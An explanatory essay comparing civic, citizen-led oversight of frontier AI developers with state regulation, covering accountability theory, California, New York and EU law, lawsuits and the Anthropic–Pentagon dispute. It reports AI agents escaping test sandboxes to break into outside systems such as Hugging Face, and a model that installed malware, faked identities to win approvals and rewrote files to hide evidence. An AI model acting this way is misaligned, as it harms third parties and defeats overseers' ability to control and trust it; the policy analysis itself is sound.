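# Citizen-led oversight bodies for private AI developers compared with state regulation

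## What is being compared?

A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems and are known as frontier AI companies. Their work can affect people who have never dealt with them, which raises the question of who should oversee them. One answer is state regulation, in which legislatures and agencies make rules under public law, and agencies, prosecutors and courts enforce them. Another is civic oversight, which is scrutiny by a body that belongs to neither the state nor the industry, such as a non-profit laboratory that tests models or a campaign group. A civic body is citizen-led only if ordinary citizens, or representatives they have chosen, make the decisions and professional experts at most advise.

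Both kinds of oversight are new. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws for frontier AI companies, and the European Union has its AI Act. Civic bodies have done some of the closest inspection so far, but mostly where a company chose to give them access.

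### Holding a company to account

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that "accountable" is often little more than a word of praise. He proposed a narrower meaning, in which an actor has some obligation to explain and defend its conduct to a forum. The forum can question that account and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. A restaurant is accountable to a health inspector in this sense, because the inspector can ask for the refrigerator records, dispute them and close the kitchen. It is not accountable in quite the same way to a diner who posts a bad review, since the owner owes the diner no explanation.

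Bovens wrote about public bodies, mainly European ones, so applying his test to private companies extends it. The main difficulty is where the duty to explain comes from. A minister answers to parliament because parliament delegated power to the minister, but nobody delegated power to an AI company. However, Bovens allows for forums that never delegated power, such as courts, and for obligations that an actor takes on voluntarily, such as agreeing to an optional audit. An AI company's duty can therefore rest on a statute, a contract or its own promise, though a promise is much easier to withdraw than the other two.

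Scholars disagree about whether accountability must include consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, separates being held to account from handing over information. He prefers the looser word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, cannot punish anyone in many countries but can still be very effective at getting wrongs put right. The forum also need not impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and parliament may then put pressure on the minister. In civic oversight, a non-profit that cannot fine anybody may therefore still be part of a chain of accountability, provided that someone further along acts on its findings.

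By this definition, neither transparency alone nor consultation counts as accountability, though both are often treated as such. A company can publish a safety report without any particular forum examining it. Consultation gathers opinions before a decision, while accountability examines conduct afterwards. A citizens' panel that advises on what the rules for AI should be may therefore do valuable work without holding any company to account.

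### Five powers

The job of an overseer breaks down further. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who listed establishing facts, applying standards to conduct and building the capacity to sanction. For comparing overseers it helps to split the work into five powers:

1. **Getting information.** The overseer can demand documents, incident reports or access to a model, or can at least obtain them by consent.
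2. **Setting standards.** Somebody has to say what counts as acceptable conduct before anyone can breach it.
3. **Judging conduct.** The overseer compares what the company did with the standard and reaches a finding.
4. **Imposing penalties.** These run from fines to the loss of a licence or of a reputation.
5. **Hearing appeals.** A company may contest a finding against it, and a member of the public may contest a decision that the company made.

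Few overseers hold all five, and "the state" rarely holds them in one place. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The legislature therefore requires a standard, but the company writes much of its content. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, and the Attorney General enforces the penalties, which the law firm O'Melveny puts at up to $1 million per violation.

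### Kinds of overseer

A *state agency* acts under a statute. New York's RAISE Act sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The companies will fund the office through fees, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains.

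Industry self-regulation means that companies write and enforce their own rules, either alone or through an *industry body* that they fund and control. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded one such body to promote the safe development of frontier AI. In *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, Wong grants that these bodies move faster than legislatures and know the technology better. She also points out that lawyers and doctors regulate themselves effectively in many countries. But she worries that governments may later turn the industry's rules into law, along with the commercial priorities that shaped them.

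A *board created by a company* reviews some of that company's decisions with a degree of independence. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* describes as an independent governance body. Another is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram. Wong treats Meta's board as self-regulation. But Julie Owono, one of its founding members, calls it an attempt at independent governance in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), though she acknowledges that Meta chose many of the board's first members and is still its only funder.

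A *non-profit evaluator* employs specialists to test models or inspect a developer's safety practices. The best known is METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help. A *campaigning watchdog* publicises bad conduct and presses for better rules, sometimes successfully. For example, the California Legislature (2025) lists Encode and two other advocacy groups as the source of SB 53. Such groups are small compared with the firms they watch, and the human rights organisation ICAAD complains that society asks groups with the smallest budgets to monitor systems that cost trillions.

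Finally, a *citizens' assembly* is a group of people chosen by lot to mirror a population. Members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Bovens mentions public panels as an early step towards accountability to society at large, but doubts that many of them amount to accountability yet, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose sanctions.

In their usual forms, the six differ as follows.

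| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who pays | Powers it usually has |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Government, under a statute | Taxpayers, or fees on the companies | Information, standards, judgement and penalties; courts hear appeals |
| Industry body | Member companies | Member companies | Standards; information that members agree to share |
| Board created by a company | The company at first, sometimes the board itself later | The company, directly or through a trust | Judgement and some appeals, within limits the company sets |
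| Non-profit evaluator | Its own directors | Donors and grants, sometimes fees | Information by consent; judgement |
| Campaigning watchdog | Its own directors or members | Donors and members | Public judgement; influence over standards |
| Citizens' assembly | Organisers, by lot | Usually the public body that convenes it | Recommendations, which others may ignore |

"Non-governmental", "independent" and "citizen-led" are three different properties, and a body can have any of them without the others. An industry body is non-governmental but not independent of the industry. A national audit office is part of the state but may be quite independent of the ministries it audits. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people decide the conclusions, even if a government chose the topic and funded the assembly. METR is non-governmental, and it took no payment for its 2026 investigation of OpenAI, according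 to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But it is not citizen-led, because its staff are experts whom the public did not choose.

Independence is also a matter of degree, and a body can be independent of some parties but not others. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 create a framework for outside audits of AI systems and a register of auditors, with standards for their independence. Meeting such standards would make an auditor more trustworthy, but it would not give the auditor legitimacy, the right to make decisions for others. An agency that answers to an elected government may have a better claim to that right.

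### A hypothetical incident

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier AI company is testing how well an unreleased model can break into computers. The test is supposed to run in a sealed environment with no internet access, but the seal has a gap. The model gets out, enters the server of an unrelated business and copies some passwords. Nobody is injured, and the business notices nothing. Some weeks later, an engineer at the company reads the logs and realises what happened, but nobody outside the company knows yet.

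Something similar happened in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which the company's Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April, and the review began in late July. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In the better-known case that prompted the review, the victim did notice. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. The hypothetical case rules out discovery by the victim.

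*Who could find out?* California's law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident it recognises require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied these conditions to the Hugging Face break-in and found each one open to dispute. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena also object that a company often cannot tell whether an incident qualifies without the facts that a report is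 supposed to bring out. A California official later told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack had not met the threshold, so the quieter hypothetical incident would very likely fall below it too.

A civic body is no better placed, because it would learn of the break-in only if the company told it or an employee leaked the news. It would not receive even mandatory reports directly, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and provides only for an anonymised annual summary from 2027. The most likely outside channel is an employee who goes to the authorities, and the law protects certain whistleblowers.

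*Who could investigate?* Once an incident is public, the state has more power to investigate it than a citizen-led body. California's Attorney General announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 and was planning formal proceedings, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's authority is debatable because the AI Act contains exemptions for research. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, whether the Act applies depends largely on where the hacked server is and who uses it.

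A non-profit can investigate a developer at the developer's invitation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report spending six days on OpenAI's premises to study how the models had behaved. Mission Local reported that they had agreed beforehand not to examine how well the company had responded.

*Who could punish?* Only the state can impose a fine, and it may not be able to in this case. SB 53 penalises breaches of its own duties, so a company does not break the reporting rule by staying silent about an incident it had no duty to report. If the AI Act applies, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The hacked business could sue, but only after someone tells it that it has grounds to. Watchdogs can use publicity, which Bovens would count as an informal consequence, but they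 also need to know the facts first.

*Who could order a halt?* Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first saw signs of trouble, without any outsider making it do so. SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to stop a test. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to maintain a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2026 he asked state agencies for advice on requiring a kill switch and on making companies report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Someone would still need the authority to order the switch's use, and a civic body would have that authority only if a law or the company granted it.

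### The call for a "third way"

Owono's March 2026 article in Just Security starts from distrust of both companies and governments. Anthropic had just weakened the central commitment of its safety policy, and the US Department of Defense had labelled the same company a "supply chain risk", which some commentators saw as political retaliation. Owono calls for a "third way" between corporate self-regulation and state enforcement, independent of both and answerable only to the public interest. It would combine oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users. She wants the boards to make decisions that bind the companies they oversee, choose their own members and draw on an industry-wide fund. She does not settle where the power to bind companies would come from. A company could grant it by contract or a state could grant it by law, but a board that relied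 on either would be somewhat less independent than the proposal suggests.

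## What can a state do that a civic body cannot?

The case for state regulation starts with binding power, which a legislature can create itself but Owono's boards would have to get from someone else. An agency with statutory authority can demand records that a company would prefer to keep private, and can go to court if the company refuses. Civic bodies have done good work with companies that cooperate, but companies with something to hide have the least reason to cooperate.

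The case is stronger for some powers than for others. Most of the recent evidence comes from the AI break-ins of summer 2026.

### Documents and testimony

A state can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce records or give evidence that a court can enforce. OpenAI received several in 2026. In June, New York Attorney General Letitia James served one on behalf of 42 states, seeking information about advertising, health data and the treatment of minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued another in August over the Hugging Face attack. Around the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served one covering OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative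 Subpoena* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI "civil investigative demands" in October. The FTC used the 50-page demands, which work much like subpoenas, to seek internal records on security failures, safeguards, privacy and marketing, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. The FTC is relying on a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, as The Indian Express reported. Marketing is relevant because a company that advertises careful testing without doing it may be deceiving its customers.

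Official questioning seems to have uncovered facts the public did not have. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and most of the 80 may have been much less serious than the Hugging Face attack. METR, by contrast, had agreed to limits on what it would examine.

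A company can still resist a subpoena. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Attorney General Rob Bonta's office several times, according to Myrow (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The state can next use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautions that the public may learn little if the two sides settle before trial.

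Civic groups, like governments, can sometimes obtain a company's files through discovery in a lawsuit. On 29 September, a public interest law non-profit sued OpenAI over the same attack, nearly seven weeks before California did (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). But a civic group has to find a legal claim that a judge will accept, and it generally has to sue before it can demand anything. SB 53 is little help, because it gives private parties no right to sue over a company's failure to comply (National Law Review, 2026, *Client Alert*).

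### Companies that refuse

Voluntary oversight has a hold-out problem. In a hypothetical market worth $100 billion a year, five companies with equal shares each finish a new model on the same day. A respected non-profit offers each of them a safety audit that takes eight weeks. Four accept, but the fifth refuses and releases its model immediately.

For eight weeks the fifth company has the newest model on sale, and a tenth of each rival's customers switch to it. Each rival's market share falls from 20% to 18%, and the fifth company's rises to 28%. The non-profit also learns nothing about the fifth company, which may have needed the audit most.

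Suppose a civic body asks five AI companies to hold back their new models for an eight-week audit. Four agree, and they lose customers to the fifth, which refuses. If all five had waited, none would have lost customers. When their next models are ready, each of the four may therefore be willing to accept an audit if all the others do, but refuse if even one will not. A state can solve this with a law that applies to all five, provided that companies lose more by breaking it than by obeying it.

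Customers might prefer an audited model, as a hospital or a bank probably would, and a developer that refused an audit could then lose sales. But many of the risks fall on non-customers, such as a business whose server a model breaks into during a test, and buyers have less reason to care about those risks.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has this problem even though it belongs to a government. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that the institute tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers and cannot approve or ban anything. Its tests have still been useful. In one, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software, created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Nobody had specifically told it to do this, and the researchers stopped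 the exercise after about an hour.

Then, on 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. This had never happened with an Anthropic model before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director later wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. Later in September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until US authorities had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

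Britain regained its access in October, after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. When reporters asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). A British statute could make testing a condition of selling in Britain. A reluctant company would then have to allow testing or leave the British market, but the US government could still object.

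The US federal government has also relied on companies' consent. In late September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The commitment is voluntary, whereas SB 53 binds any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and adds heavier duties for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

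### Fines

In the example, the company that refused the audit gained eight points of market share, worth $8 billion a year in sales if it keeps them. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would do little to deter it. The AI Act's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, would hurt more. If the company sold nothing else, its sales would be $28 billion and its maximum fine $840 million. Whether that fine would exceed what the company gained by refusing depends on how much of the extra $8 billion is profit.

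The state lawsuits rest mostly on general consumer protection law, which allows penalties for each violation. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. It named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states sued in October, accusing OpenAI of harming children and misleading the public about safety testing. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and keeps improving them.

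California sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November. It wants $2,500 from each for every violation it can prove, plus any profits the company made through the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would come to $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for each person a misleading statement reached.

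Cases of this kind can be expensive. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, and promised stronger protections for children, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News, *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. No frontier AI company has yet faced anything similar over its safety practices. As of early December 2026, no penalty had come to light under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, or in any of the state lawsuits against OpenAI.

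A civic body can damage a company's reputation, which may matter a good deal to a company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in the autumn of 2026. But a civic body cannot fine the company, and the damage depends on whether people notice.

### Stopping a product

In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both, as ITPro reported. No non-profit could have imposed such a restriction. However, it applied to careful and careless foreign users alike, and the president's influence over such decisions is a separate concern.

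Courts can also stop an activity through an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. California wants one that would change how OpenAI builds and tests its models. Arkansas, one of the eight states that sued in October, goes further, asking a court to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until more safeguards are in place, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

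Courts usually can't issue an injunction quickly enough to stop an emergency. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. A judge could hardly have halted that run in time, but could order the company to install an automatic cut-off for future ones.

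On 18 November, California officials recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations, which are not yet law, would also have the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards, and would let it cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

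The European Commission already has some of these powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself and, if necessary, require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It has not yet ordered a withdrawal.

### Whistleblowers and secrets

A state can make it illegal to dismiss an employee for raising concerns. A civic body cannot, though it can find her a lawyer, publish what she reveals and keep her name confidential. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue over retaliation. Developers must also set up internal channels for such concerns and tell the employees about their rights.

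The whistleblower protection has gaps. Late amendments to the bill narrowed the group of workers who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had sought, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. In the hypothetical incident, the engineer who found the break-in would need to check whether she was covered before reporting it. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to review their reports. The law provides that the office "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review the public's (text reproduced by CounselStack).

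States also control access to official secrets. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon may require comparing its answers with classified information, and only a government can clear people to see it. An outside expert can receive clearance, but she depends on the government to keep it and cannot freely publish what she learns. Little of this work is public, so this argument is based more on logic than on any record of success.

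Under SB 53, the emergency office must restrict reports on a developer's internal use of its models to staff who need to see them, and officials must weigh national security and trade secrets before passing incident reports to other parts of government. This might make companies franker, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the office acted sensibly on what it received.

### Due process and appeal

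A company has more protection when a state accuses it than when a non-profit criticises it unfairly. It can respond to the non-profit by publishing a rebuttal, or perhaps by suing for defamation. In the San Francisco case, OpenAI can see the allegations, answer them and contest the evidence, and California must prove each violation before it can collect a penalty for it. If OpenAI loses, it can appeal. A company can likewise challenge a European Commission fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

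These protections partly benefit the company, but they also give a finding more authority, because a judgment that has survived hostile cross-examination is harder to dismiss as the opinion of people who never liked the company. A civic body can write an appeal procedure into its own rules, but it cannot make anyone accept the result. Due process takes time, though, and none of the cases over the 2026 break-ins has produced a ruling that anyone could appeal.

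### How well the powers have worked

Even some legislators who have passed AI laws doubt that government can act quickly enough. In September 2026, the three legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois AI laws publicly asked the leading companies to negotiate their own safety pact, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they expected advances in AI would probably outrun "the current speed of government action". The legislators added that the pact should not replace legislation.

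In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside safety audits and a kill switch, according to CalMatters. More than two years later, his officials recommended independent testing and a shutdown power, which the legislature would still have to pass.

A state can act faster under existing laws than by passing new ones. In 2023, Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quoted Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, as saying that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Bonta needed no new statute to sue OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack. He used California's Unfair Competition Law and the old doctrine of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. It is uncertain whether a judge will agree that testing an AI model can be a public nuisance. METR was still quicker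 than Bonta, publishing its findings in August, before he served his subpoena in September.

Governments have also been short of people who understand the technology. Eric Schmidt, Google's former executive chairman, said in 2023 that nobody in government could get AI oversight right, and that he would rather let the companies set reasonable boundaries. Late in 2025, after the legislature had passed SB 53 and made Bonta responsible for enforcing it, his office was still planning to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *Client Alert* (2025).

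Schmidt's claim now looks too strong. Britain's AISI employs specialists who can test the most capable models, and the European Commission takes advice from a scientific panel that includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. But expertise and compulsory power often belong to different bodies. AISI has the testers but no right to demand a model, while an attorney general can issue subpoenas but has had to look for staff who can interpret the answers.

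Keeping experts is also difficult. Ziosi and a dozen co-authors wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to SB 53, for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It reports that one contributor later joined California's emergency office, another went to Anthropic, and an adviser to the project moved to OpenAI.

The same guide describes SB 53 as an attempt to "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. The guide defends this as a way to gather evidence before committing to stricter rules that might be wrong. That is reasonable when nobody knows which rules would work. So far, though, the law relies more on trust than on verification. A large developer writes its own assessment of the risks from using its models internally and sends the state a summary, normally every three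 months. The Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory incident report. The guide concludes that California needs stronger means of evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. A new state scheme for approving private auditors may help with evaluation.

Defenders of the law can reply that a disclosure under SB 53 is worth more than a voluntary one, because a large developer risks a penalty if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance. That risk can deter lying, but it helps less when a company reports accurately on a narrow set of questions or has not noticed what its own models are doing.

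The argument in Europe is about the scope of the AI Act's research exemption, which some lawyers read as covering every model still being tested. That reading could matter a great deal in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI has said that an internal research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible.

The Commission could take its official's view that the Act applies once a model escapes, but it would then have little say over how a company prepares its tests.

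The other is broader. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, Article 55 of the Act requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a company could breach the Act before any model escaped. The argument seems strongest when the company already sells such models in Europe, and weaker when it concerns a research model the company never intends to release. Both companies have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to reduce risks and report safety incidents, according to Punto Informatico.

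Many of these powers have not been used in practice so far, and AI policy more broadly has a similar problem. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) examined AI policy in 135 countries and found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework was active. The index covers government policies on AI in general, up to September 2025, so it cannot show how well regulators handle companies like OpenAI. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a statute is being enforced.

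The European Commission's powers were only four months old in early December, a short time for such a complex case. By then it had sent each company two requests for information and was studying the replies, received on 24 November. Bloomberg expected formal proceedings in December or January. If they go ahead, the Commission will have to defend one of its readings of the research exemption, which OpenAI and Anthropic can contest in court.

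## Are governments neutral overseers of AI companies?

A government that can question, fine and stop an AI company can also misuse those powers. Owono's call for a "third way" drew partly on the US Department of Defense's treatment of Anthropic in early 2026, and courts have since disagreed about whether that treatment was lawful. People can mean at least four things when they call a government neutral:

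1. **Neutrality between companies.** Rival developers face the same rules, even if some of them have criticised the government.
2. **Neutrality between parties.** Officials enforce the rules in the same way whichever party is in office and whichever party a company seems to favour.
3. **Neutrality between the state and the public.** Officials do not put the state's own interests, for example as a buyer of AI or as a military power, ahead of the public's.
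4. **Neutrality between citizens and foreigners.** People abroad get the same protection as the country's own citizens.

A government can treat AI companies equally and still put its own wishes ahead of its citizens' privacy. It would do so if it ordered every developer to remove all limits on surveillance.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon was an Anthropic customer before the dispute. US intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in July 2025 the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department asked it to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up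 most of its other restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. He threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the label treats a company as a danger to national security and the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential.

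Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government had never before applied this designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

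The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, wrote after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government backed away from the claim. Its remaining argument was a lack of "trust", for which it cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that on 4 March, just after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close here" on a contract. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic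 for its speech, denied it a proper hearing and gone beyond what the law allowed.

The D.C. Circuit court of appeals reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, partly because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On free speech, the judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain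 risk (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

Because the rulings concern different laws, both can stand for now, and the government needs only one win to keep Claude out of much federal work. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case in October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration urged the court to refuse. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

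Hegseth's best argument was that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic, and a company that could veto lawful military operations would hold power nobody gave it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

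This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. Anthropic's own lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and Lin agreed that the department may choose its suppliers. The requirement that developers accept every lawful use came from a memorandum Hegseth issued in January, not from Congress.

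By Lin's account, the government punished one company for disagreeing with it, and so was not neutral between companies. The D.C. Circuit viewed the government's motive more charitably. Even on that view, the Pentagon was a customer ruling on its own dispute with a supplier. It wanted fewer limits on its use of AI, including for surveillance, so it is a poor judge of how many limits the public needs.

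The courts did act as a check, but slowly. Lin's final ruling came six months after Hegseth's announcement. In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation because it considered possible financial harm to one company less important than keeping judges out of military procurement during a war. A week after Lin's ruling, Michael declared that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

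### Approval without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that invites developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* bars anyone from treating it as authority for mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

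Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, describes a "government by phone call" in which officials indicate what they want and the companies comply because they don't want to risk the consequences of refusing. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to sue the government while they are preparing to go public. Leicht finds the arrangement objectionable and doubts that it is quite constitutional. He would still use it to get independent evaluators into the companies, since he does not expect Congress to pass a law in time.

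Informal power makes bias hard to detect. Suppose two companies submit equally capable models on the same day, and the government clears one after five days and the other after thirty. The company that waited longer can ask for an explanation based on the government's published criteria, but if the criteria are secret, it can only guess whether officials were worried about the model or annoyed with the company. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

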